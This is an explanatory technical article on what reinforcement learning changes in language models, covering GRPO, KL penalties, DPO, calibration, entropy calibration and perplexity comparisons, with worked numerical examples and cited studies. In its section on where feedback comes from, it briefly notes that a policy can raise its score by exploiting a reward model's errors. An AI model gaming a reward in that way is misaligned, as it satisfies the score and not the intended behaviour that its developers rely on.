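# Measuring what reinforcement learning changes in a language model

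## How feedback training works and what a diagnostic must show

Reinforcement learning from feedback further trains a language model after a much longer phase in which the model learns to predict text. The model writes responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. ChatGPT made the method widely known in late 2022, and the reasoning models that followed depend on it heavily. Each update can change billions of numerical parameters based on a single score per response, so researchers can't tell from the procedure alone what the model will do differently and have to measure it. They can examine the probabilities the model gives to texts, the text it writes, or its internal activations, and these measurements do not always agree.

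### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and whatever it has generated so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next actions, so a language model is a policy whose actions are tokens.

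Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not necessarily answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example with the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush's name and then ran on into fragments of web pages about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a further-trained version of the same model, answered in two sentences and stopped. Base training can include more than raw text, though. For the Olmo 3 family of open models, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) deliberately added instruction data and worked reasoning to the later part of base training (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

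Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses, using the same loss as in pretraining but computed only on the response tokens. Preference optimisation follows. People or other models compare pairs of responses, and training moves the model towards the preferred ones. Many recipes then add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

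The proportions of data used at each stage of training have changed. By Lambert's count, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used about 10,000 SFT examples, 33,000 prompts for comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, from 2024, used roughly a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers.

Many models depart from this order. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, then with SFT on about 800,000 samples, mostly filtered from the RL checkpoint's output, and then with reinforcement learning again. Training for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 ends with distillation, in which developers train separate specialist models and then train a single final model to match the specialists' predictions on text that the final model generates. Much of the reinforcement learning may therefore have been done on the specialists.

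### One update, step by step

An update starts with a batch of prompts. The current policy generates several responses to each; the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model used 16, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Suppose one prompt is an arithmetic problem, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 responses are right. The average reward is 0.25. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm in that OLMo 2 run, compares each response with its group by computing an advantage:

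$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. When all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the reward part of the update.

The algorithm then updates the parameters to make tokens from above-average responses more probable and tokens from below-average responses less probable. GRPO usually gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a stock opening phrase in a correct solution gets the same weight as the step that solved the problem. This is one reason to expect incidental changes alongside the intended ones.

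Clipping is one of two mechanisms that limit how far an update moves the model, and it works within a batch. Developers commonly take between one and four gradient steps on the same responses, and the algorithm tracks the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when sampled. A token with positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once this ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, such a token sampled at probability 0.10 stops contributing above 0.12, although gradients from other tokens can still raise its probability. A token with negative advantage stops contributing once the ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$.

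The KL penalty is meant to keep a model near its starting point during training. It subtracts from the reward a multiple $\beta$ of the model's divergence from a frozen reference copy, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Clipping cannot keep the model close over thousands of updates, because it compares the model with a version that changes with every batch. The OLMo 2 run set $\beta$ to 0.1 and the learning rate to $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Lambert notes that many reasoning runs now switch the penalty off, so if an RL-tuned model is close to its starting point, interpreting that result requires knowing whether its training used the penalty.

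Since the responses come from the policy itself, updates tend to make already likely responses more likely. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) makes this precise for the part of the update that depends on how similar the model's feature vectors (its internal summaries of the text so far) are across contexts. If those similarities are never negative, a rewarded sample raises the log-probability of the sampled token more than that of any other token, in every context. The condition looks realistic, since the average cosine similarity was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, and the lowest value in either model was 0.04. The theorem leaves out the other part of the update, which comes from changes in the features themselves and can move probabilities in other directions.

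### Where the feedback comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network that developers fit to human comparisons. The standard version models the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 as $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reward model's scores for the two responses and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A response that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and the policy can raise its score as easily through the reward model's errors as through better responses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code. This removes the reward model's errors but restricts the method to tasks that a program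 can check.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor fresh samples. It exploits a formula for the policy that best trades reward against KL divergence, and trains directly on pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$ to the same prompt $x$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

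Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. As Lambert points out, training often lowers the probability of both responses but lowers the rejected one further, and the lost probability has to go to responses that are in neither the chosen nor the rejected data. A DPO model may therefore fail a check of whether the chosen responses became more likely, even if training worked as designed.

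### The basic measures

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$\log P(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 have a joint log-probability of −4.38 (all logarithms are natural). Longer texts almost always have lower log-probabilities, so researchers often report perplexity, $\exp(-\tfrac{1}{T}\log P(x))$. The three tokens above have a perplexity of 4.3, as if the model had chosen among 4.3 equally likely options at each step.

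Entropy needs no particular continuation. It describes how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Say a base model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the RL-tuned model gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Entropy falls from 1.03 nats to 0.39. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions:

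$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.37 nats with the tuned model as $P$ and the base model as $Q$, and 0.52 nats with the roles reversed. The order matters because $P$ supplies the weights for averaging the log-ratio. There are too many possible whole responses to sum over, so researchers sample responses from $P$ and average the log-ratio over those, which means the choice of direction determines which model's text they measure on.

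On-policy text is text that the model itself generated. Off-policy text comes from anywhere else, such as a person, an encyclopedia or another model. A response from the RL-tuned model is on-policy for that model and off-policy for its base. Lambert notes that people who work on preference tuning also count text from an earlier checkpoint of the same model as on-policy, while the stricter convention requires the exact current parameters. The distinction matters for measurement because reinforcement learning updates the model in contexts that the model itself produced. A test on newspaper articles measures how well the tuned model predicts other people's prose, which could stay almost constant while the model's own answers change completely.

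### Four demands on a diagnostic

A useful diagnostic should change when reinforcement learning has changed the model. Entropy can fail to do this. If training changes the probabilities of three tokens from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the most likely token changes but the entropy stays the same. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.27 nats, which shows that they differ but not which token became more likely.

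A diagnostic's result should also stay the same when reinforcement learning changed nothing relevant. Benchmark scores often fail this requirement. Ettinger and colleagues cite two ways these scores mislead about RLVR. When earlier training data contained the test questions, rewards unrelated to correctness can raise scores as much as rewards for correct answers. Repairing the prompt template can also raise scores by more than the reinforcement learning does. In either case, it would be wrong to conclude from the higher score that the reward taught the model to reason.

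The diagnostic also has to separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of other training stages. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) examined how language models choose between risky options and found a gap between reasoning models and conversational ones. The stage-by-stage Olmo 3 checkpoints showed no systematic change from either DPO or RLVR, and the pattern was consistent with a difference that arose during SFT. A few checkpoints from one model family can't settle where the gap comes from, but a comparison of finished models alone could not have separated the effect of SFT from that of reinforcement learning.

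Finally, a diagnostic should pass an intervention test. If a measured quantity explains a change in behaviour, altering that quantity should alter the behaviour. Tomihari noticed that during reinforcement learning the classifier reached its final state sooner than other parameters. The classifier is the last matrix in the network and turns features into logits. This observation alone is a correlation, so Tomihari then trained in two stages, first the classifier alone and then all the parameters, and reported faster optimisation and higher confidence. That is better evidence that the classifier affects how training proceeds, but it doesn't show which behaviours the classifier's changes produce.

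### The models needed for comparison

Meeting these demands takes more than one model. The base model shows what was there before any tuning, and a checkpoint from the end of each stage shows when a change appeared. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists open families that supply such checkpoints:

| Family | Public checkpoints, in order | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | base, SFT, DPO, first RLVR stage, final | RLVR |
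| OLMo 2 7B, 13B and 32B | base, SFT, DPO, final | RLVR |
| Olmo 3 7B and 3.1 32B (Instruct) | base, SFT, DPO, final | RLVR |
| Tülu 3 8B | SFT, DPO, final (on Meta's Llama 3.1 base) | RLVR |
| Tülu 2 7B and 13B | SFT, DPO | DPO |
| Zephyr 7B | base (Mistral), SFT, DPO | DPO |

Checkpoint labels need to be checked against the training history. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, compares a base, an SFT and an "aligned" checkpoint in each of seven families. In four of them (Olmo 3, SmolLM2, Zephyr and Tülu 3), the aligned model is a DPO release, so a shift between the SFT and aligned checkpoints is evidence about preference optimisation, not reinforcement learning proper. The SFT stage can also include more training than its label suggests. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* mentions that the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct SFT model started from the reasoning variant's SFT checkpoint,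 so its distance from the base model reflects two rounds of SFT. Ai2's RL-Zero models avoid these intermediate stages because Ai2 applied RLVR directly to the Olmo 3 base, using data it had cleared of overlap with earlier training.

Stage checkpoints alone can't show whether the reward caused a change, because the RL stage also brought new prompts and more gradient steps. A matched SFT control addresses this by starting from the same checkpoint and using the same prompts and a similar amount of training, but imitating good responses instead of optimising reward. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives an example of strict matching, although it studies a different question, whether a model's probabilities can be used to tell which texts it saw in training. Its treated and control models went through every later stage on byte-identical datasets, and it scored all models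 on the same tokens in the same positions. However, one RLVR stage ran on a different version of the graphics card.

A comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning can't be matched that closely, because the model generates its own training data during an RL run. The closest available control is probably rejection sampling, in which the model generates responses, a scorer picks the best, and ordinary SFT trains the model to imitate them. This control uses the same scorer and the same source of text as the RL run. However, it doesn't explicitly train the model away from bad responses, and its data isn't continually refreshed unless the sampling is repeated.

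This is rarely possible with closed models, whose developers publish neither the intermediate checkpoints nor a full account of the training. Lambert describes leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude as products of many rounds of training. Outsiders can even be wrong about which method was used, as they were when they attributed the habits of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to RLHF. Downloadable weights help only partly, because the base model may not be released, as Ettinger and colleagues note of Qwen 3 32B. The best-controlled evidence on what reinforcement learning changes therefore comes mostly from models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, with RL stages that are small by the standards of the leading laboratories, and applying it to the largest systems is an extrapolation.

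## Why predicting text and earning reward are different objectives

A model that predicts text as well as possible gives different probabilities to the same continuations than a model that earns as much reward as possible, even if both have learned the same facts. Suppose that after a certain prompt, the next word in the training data is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. The best predictor gives "tea" a probability of 0.7. A model that earned one point whenever its sampled word matched the data would do best by writing "tea" every time.

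### Log loss and frequencies

In pretraining, the loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If $P$ is the distribution of continuations in the data and $Q$ is the model's distribution, the average loss is

$$L(Q) = -\sum_i P_i \log Q_i = H(P) + D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

The entropy $H(P)$ depends only on the data, and the KL divergence is zero only when $Q$ equals $P$, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. In the example, a model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 nats. A model that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.76, and the extra 0.15 is the KL divergence. Statisticians call log loss a proper scoring rule because reporting the true probability always gives the best expected score.

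Because a base model is trained to predict text, one can read its probabilities as estimates of how often a continuation follows in text like the training data. That may differ from how often the continuation is true. If most pages on a subject repeat a misconception, a perfect predictor gives the misconception a high probability.

No real model reaches the minimum loss, but Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that base models should still be close to calibrated. Suppose a model gives its most likely answers a probability of 70% on some group of questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. Lowering those probabilities would reduce the loss, so pretraining should already have made this correction if it is easy to learn. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would reduce the loss.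 The argument relies on the fairly weak assumption that pretraining finds the easy corrections.

### Reward without a penalty

Expected reward, $\sum_i Q_i r_i$, rises whenever probability moves from a lower-scoring response to a higher-scoring one, even if the distribution is already lopsided. The model in the example earns an average of 0.58 points when it gives "tea" a probability of 0.7, and 0.70 points when it gives "tea" a probability of 1. Minimizing log loss would not produce that second policy, because the loss on "coffee" goes to infinity as its probability goes to zero.

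Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this result "distribution collapse". They point out that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text, the best policy would still produce only the top-scoring text.

If several responses share the top score, as they normally do in RLVR, where every correct response earns 1, then every way of dividing the probability among them is optimal. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, claim that any optimum puts all the probability on a single response, but they prove only that such an optimum exists. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) claims only that reward training can in practice leave much of the probability on single outputs. When that happens among equally correct answers, the cause must be in how training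 proceeds. One possible cause is that updates tend to reinforce whatever the policy already samples, a tendency Tomihari analysed.

### The compromise in RLHF

With RLHF's KL penalty included, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\, r(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

To find the best policy, define a candidate that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward, with $Z$ as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

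$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \beta \log Z$. When this expression replaces $r(x)$ in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that the result was already known in the control-as-inference literature. DPO's loss is also derived from the formula for $\pi^*$.

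If a prompt has four possible answers, the reference is the base model, and $\beta$ is 0.5, then a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's probability by $e^2$, or about 7.39, before normalisation.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Base × exp(reward/β) | Tuned, β = 0.5 | Tuned, β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.129 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 2.217 | 0.572 | 0.667 |
| C | 0.15 | 1 | 1.108 | 0.286 | 0.333 |
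| D | 0.05 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0 |

Average reward rises from 0.45 to 0.86. Entropy falls from 1.14 to 1.00 nats, and the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base is 0.36 nats, so the objective is 0.86 − 0.5 × 0.36, or 0.68. Always answering B would earn a reward of 1 but raise the divergence to 1.20 nats, giving an objective of 0.40, which is lower than the base model's 0.45.

B is twice as probable as C both before and after tuning, because they earn the same reward. This ratio stays the same as $\beta$ approaches zero, while the probabilities of A and D go to zero and the entropy falls to 0.64 nats. With no penalty at all, the ratio could be anything. When $\beta$ is small, small differences in reward greatly change the probabilities. If C earned 0.9 instead of 1, then at $\beta = 0.01$ B would be about 44,000 times as probable as C.

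### The Bayesian reading

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, in which a prior probability times the likelihood of some evidence gives an updated, or posterior, probability. Korbak and colleagues take the reference model as the prior and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ as the likelihood. In the example, the prior odds of a rewarded answer are 0.45 to 0.55, and multiplying them by 7.39 for the evidence gives about 6 to 1, or 86%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that the reward is near-conclusive evidence when $\beta$ is small and leads to only a modest update when $\beta$ is large.

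On this reading, training moves the policy towards a fixed target distribution, and it can fail in two ways. The target may encode the wrong preferences, or the policy may not reach the target, perhaps because no setting of the network's parameters can represent it. Comparing the tuned model with its base can't by itself distinguish these failures, because it shows only the combined result.

Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that reward maximisation degenerates without the divergence term, and that some methods that minimise a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning. They concede that their account is preliminary. It doesn't explain why average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in one set of RLHF experiments, and it offers little help in choosing $\beta$.

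The Bayesian reading also doesn't turn tuned probabilities back into beliefs about the world, because after reinforcement learning a probability reflects a choice at least as much as a belief. Suppose a base model cannot distinguish between the questions in some group. Its first answer is right on 60% of them and its second on 40%, and it gives the answers those probabilities. A reward for correctness then averages 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises the first answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.92. The average reward improves, because the share of sampled answers that are right goes up from 52% to 58%. But the first answer is still right only 60% of the time, and 0.92 is how often the best policy chooses it.

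### Calibration before and after tuning

Calibration gives a way to test this. A model is calibrated if answers to which it gives 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

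A model's confidence in an answer can be the probability of the answer's tokens, the share of repeated samples that agree on the answer, or a number the model writes down. These measures can give very different results for the same model.

The early evidence came from token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated when the prompt listed the lettered options. An RLHF policy trained from the same models looked badly miscalibrated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4 was highly calibrated after pretraining and much less so after post-training, as measured on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The two versions were about equally accurate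 on multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams, so a general loss of knowledge probably does not explain the worse calibration. OpenAI did not separate the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of post-training.

Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired their RLHF policy's calibration by raising the sampling temperature to 2.5, which divides every logit by 2.5 before the softmax. The same value worked on three evaluations. The formula for $\pi^*$ suggests that a single temperature can reverse the effect of tuning exactly if reward rises in proportion to the base log-probability, because tuning then raises every base probability to the same power. But temperature never changes which answer is most probable, so no temperature could restore A to first place in the four-answer example. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that temperature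 can't fix. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, later improved on a single temperature by predicting a separate one for each token.

To measure confidence in free-text answers, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted together. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many instruction-tuned versions were not, and these were usually overconfident. The most informative comparison was between the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints of the Zephyr family. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated.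 The theory predicts this pattern because SFT uses log loss and DPO does not, but the comparison covers only one model family.

In their experiments, base models became miscalibrated without any reinforcement learning when they reasoned step by step before answering mathematics questions. The models were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples. Comparing a base model that answers directly with an RL-tuned model that reasons first therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of reasoning.

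### What RLVR does to stated confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) directly to the Qwen2.5-7B base model. It trained the model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which had been removed, and asked the model to state its confidence. On the training task, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37, which suggests better calibration. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

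The fall in ECE on the training task is misleading. A model that gave 100% confidence for every answer and was right 63% of the time would have an ECE of exactly 0.37. The tuned model's stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Its ECE probably fell only because more of its answers were right. Ma and colleagues warn about this effect and report a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. In their RLVR run on Qwen3-8B, this overconfidence error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on problems from a math competition, while average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Qwen3-8B had already gone through post-training, so these increases show the effect of further RLVR.

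The reasoning model's token probabilities were about as badly calibrated as its stated confidence. Damani and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the tokens in its final answer and got an ECE of 0.36. They explain that the model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so the tokens that repeat it get probabilities near 1. The token probabilities still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well on the training task.

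*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) studied RLHF models and found that GPT-4's verbally stated confidence was substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after temperature scaling. Anyone reporting a tuned model's calibration therefore has to specify how they measured confidence.

### Rewarding calibration directly

If a correctness reward teaches a model to guess confidently, one remedy is to change the reward. The method of Damani and colleagues asks for an answer and a stated confidence $q$, and then pays

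$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, another proper scoring rule. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20. In general, an honest report on an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2$, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. Log loss in place of the Brier score would break this. An honest report on a 50% answer would then earn about −0.19 on average, and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

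On the training task, this reward cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, with accuracy of 62.1% compared with 63.0% for ordinary RLVR. On the other datasets, it cut ECE from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large. Prompting the ordinary RLVR model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE on the training task only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Ma and colleagues dispute that a combined reward does so little harm. They show that when a model is overconfident and its confidence tends to be higher on right answers, the updates that improve accuracy and calibration move the shared parameters in opposite directions. Their method gives the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens separate rewards, and trains confidence partly towards the success rate of the whole group of samples. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it matched the accuracy of ordinary RLVR, beat the combined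 reward's accuracy by 4.3%, and reduced ECE from 0.435 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.128. Their theoretical result is compatible with the earlier one because it concerns the updates made during training, not the best possible policy.

Later work changes how the model learns to report confidence:

- *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models begin with a narrow habit of stating similar confidences, which leaves reinforcement learning little to explore. A round of SFT beforehand broadens the range, and calibration improved across 16 benchmarks.
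- *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the written number with a deterministic readout that gradient descent can train directly, which avoids the noise of sampling the number as text.

Even so, the model's probabilities over answers do not become estimated frequencies again. Its stated confidence is another output that depends on the reward used in training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) demonstrates this with rewards designed to favour overconfidence or underconfidence. The trained models tended to show the corresponding bias.

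### Entropy calibration

Language models also write open-ended text, which has no single right answer. For this kind of text, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares the entropy of a model's own generations with its log loss on human text. If the model matched human text exactly, both would equal $H(P)$, the entropy of human text. A model whose entropy is higher than its loss is underconfident and tends to become incoherent, while one whose entropy is lower is overconfident and tends to repeat itself. A bad model can still have equal entropy and loss. For example, if a model gave every token the same probability, both would equal the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

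Base models of up to 72 billion parameters failed the test when continuing encyclopedia articles, stories and computer programs. Their entropy was higher than their loss, and the gap grew as the text went on. In pretraining the context is always human-written, but in generation the model continues from its own slightly odd choices, and the errors accumulate. Larger models did only slightly better on prose. So it is safest to read a base model's probabilities as frequencies for the next token after human text, and less safe over long generations.

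Instruction tuning lowered the entropy and raised the loss on human text, much as a lower sampling temperature does. In the largest models, it lowered the entropy too far. The gap between entropy and loss closed partly because the models became worse at predicting human text, so measuring entropy alone could make the change look like a repair. Cao and colleagues compared released instruction-tuned models with their base models, so they can't tell how much of the shift came from reinforcement learning.

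### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the optimum of a fixed objective, and many runs stop before reaching it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a threshold. The best policy within a given KL limit has the form of $\pi^*$, with the limit determining $\beta$. However, a run that stops at the threshold may achieve less reward than that policy, for instance because some of its divergence came from style changes that don't increase reward.

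Clipping makes the result depend on the path training takes, because it compares the model with a policy that changes with every batch, while the formula uses a fixed one. Two runs with the same reward and $\beta$ but different batches can therefore end with different policies if neither converges.

In runs without a KL term, such as those of Damani and colleagues, the objective is only to maximise reward, and any variety among equally rewarded answers is there because training did not remove it. The formula doesn't determine whether B should stay twice as probable as C in such a run.

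Training in several stages complicates the formula further. If two RL stages each reached their optimum and the second used the first stage's model as its reference, the final probabilities would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(x)\, e^{r_1(x)/\beta_1 + r_2(x)/\beta_2}$. Comparing the first model with the last would give only the sum of the two scaled rewards, which limits how well we can infer either reward from probability ratios. SFT between the stages would also change the probabilities, and that change needn't follow either reward.

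## What likelihood can and cannot show

Scoring a text takes one pass through a model and no human judge, so likelihood is often the first thing researchers compare before and after reinforcement learning. The result depends on whose text they score and which model does the scoring. Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so it can hide a large change in one of them. Suppose a 1,000-token text has a perplexity of 10, and training cuts the probability of one decisive token from 0.5 to 0.005. The text's log-probability falls by 4.6 nats, but its perplexity rises only to 10.05.

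### Perplexity on outside text

An obvious test is whether a tuned model still predicts ordinary documents. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 with two tuned descendants, Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2, and OLMo with its tuned version. They label all the tuned models RLHF, although Tülu 2's last stage was DPO. Their nine corpora included Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers, news stories published after the models were built, a set of instructions with responses, and three sets of conversations with assistants.

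The tuned models had higher perplexity than their base models throughout. This is unsurprising for web pages and news, since the last stage of training no longer used log loss. But perplexity also rose on the chat data, which resembles the text that tuning is meant to improve. This is probably because a chat corpus contains many people's ways of answering, while a tuned model puts most of its probability on a few. If people give two answers to a question equally often, a model that assigns each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 nats and a perplexity of 2. A tuned model that assigns them 0.95 and 0.05 has an average loss of 1.52 nats and a perplexity of 4.6, even though the answer it usually gives is one that half the people gave.

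If the tuned probabilities were merely too extreme, a higher temperature would correct them. Li and colleagues checked whether that was the only problem with the Shannon Game, which counts how many wrong tokens a model ranks above the right one, regardless of the exact probabilities. They used LAMBADA, a set of narrative passages whose final word the model has to predict.

| Llama 2 model | Exact match | Average wrong guesses |
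|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 68.4% | 7.62 |
| 7B Chat | 56.7% | 9.99 |
| 70B base | 67.6% | 6.18 |
| 70B Chat | 66.5% | 8.64 |

Temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens, so it can't explain the extra wrong guesses. The increase in wrong guesses was uneven, though. The 70B model's exact-match score barely moved, so most of its extra wrong guesses probably came from passages it would have missed anyway.

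Li and colleagues also tried to restore the lost ability. They trained both the base and the tuned models further on text from the evaluation corpora, and the tuned models still did worse than the base models, even on instructions and chat. So the ability was not trivial to recover, but one failed fine-tuning procedure doesn't show that it was gone. Li and colleagues leave that question open.

Li and colleagues start their explanation from what the tuned models write. They sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts from both tuned and base models. They restricted the base models to likelier tokens so that both kinds of model had a similar variety of short word sequences. On average, the most common ten-token sequence in the tuned models' responses to a prompt appeared in 60% of those responses. They then lined up the responses with software for comparing DNA and protein sequences. In the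 tuned models' responses, they found identical stretches of 30 or more characters, which they call anchor spans, that recurred in the same order across many responses. The base models' responses showed no such structure.

Li and colleagues propose that anchor spans work as an outline. A model that reliably produces certain phrases could plan a long answer around them, but it would predict other people's documents less well. They also argue that any model of fixed capacity must trade off predicting against acting. There is good evidence that the phrases repeat and that prediction gets worse, but the link between the two is a hypothesis. Li and colleagues did not suppress the anchor spans to test whether long answers became incoherent or prediction recovered.

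The comparison also omits the SFT checkpoints, so imitation training may have caused part of the rise in perplexity. Cao and colleagues measured higher loss on human text after instruction tuning, which supports the basic result but doesn't settle whether imitation training contributed to it.

### Scoring the tuned model's text with the base model

Researchers can also take text that the tuned model wrote and compute its probability under the base model. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) did this for RLVR in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* and found low perplexity, whereas one might expect high perplexity if training had taught the model something foreign. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems for 500 steps, using GRPO with no KL penalty, and sampled 16 solutions to each test problem to measure perplexity.

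As training went on, the RLVR model's solutions became more probable under the base model, while the base model's solutions became less probable under the RLVR model. The base model's correct solutions had even lower probabilities under the RLVR model than its solutions overall, so training did not only make incorrect solutions less probable.

Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 58.8% to 72.7% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, although the first of these curves on its own would suggest that little had happened. During training, the model also switched almost entirely to reasoning in ordinary language, whereas the base model had written some of its solutions as Python code.

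The base model's score can miss such a switch. Suppose a base model writes code 40% of the time and prose 60% of the time, and that both are equally predictable once begun. The choice between them adds an average of 0.67 nats to the loss of a whole response. If training removes code entirely, every response makes the choice that had a probability of 0.6, which adds 0.51 nats. The average loss under the base model therefore falls by 0.16 nats per response, spread over hundreds of tokens, although a behaviour that appeared in 40% of samples has vanished. Scoring the base model's code solutions under the tuned model would reveal the change, because the tuned model would give them a very low probability.

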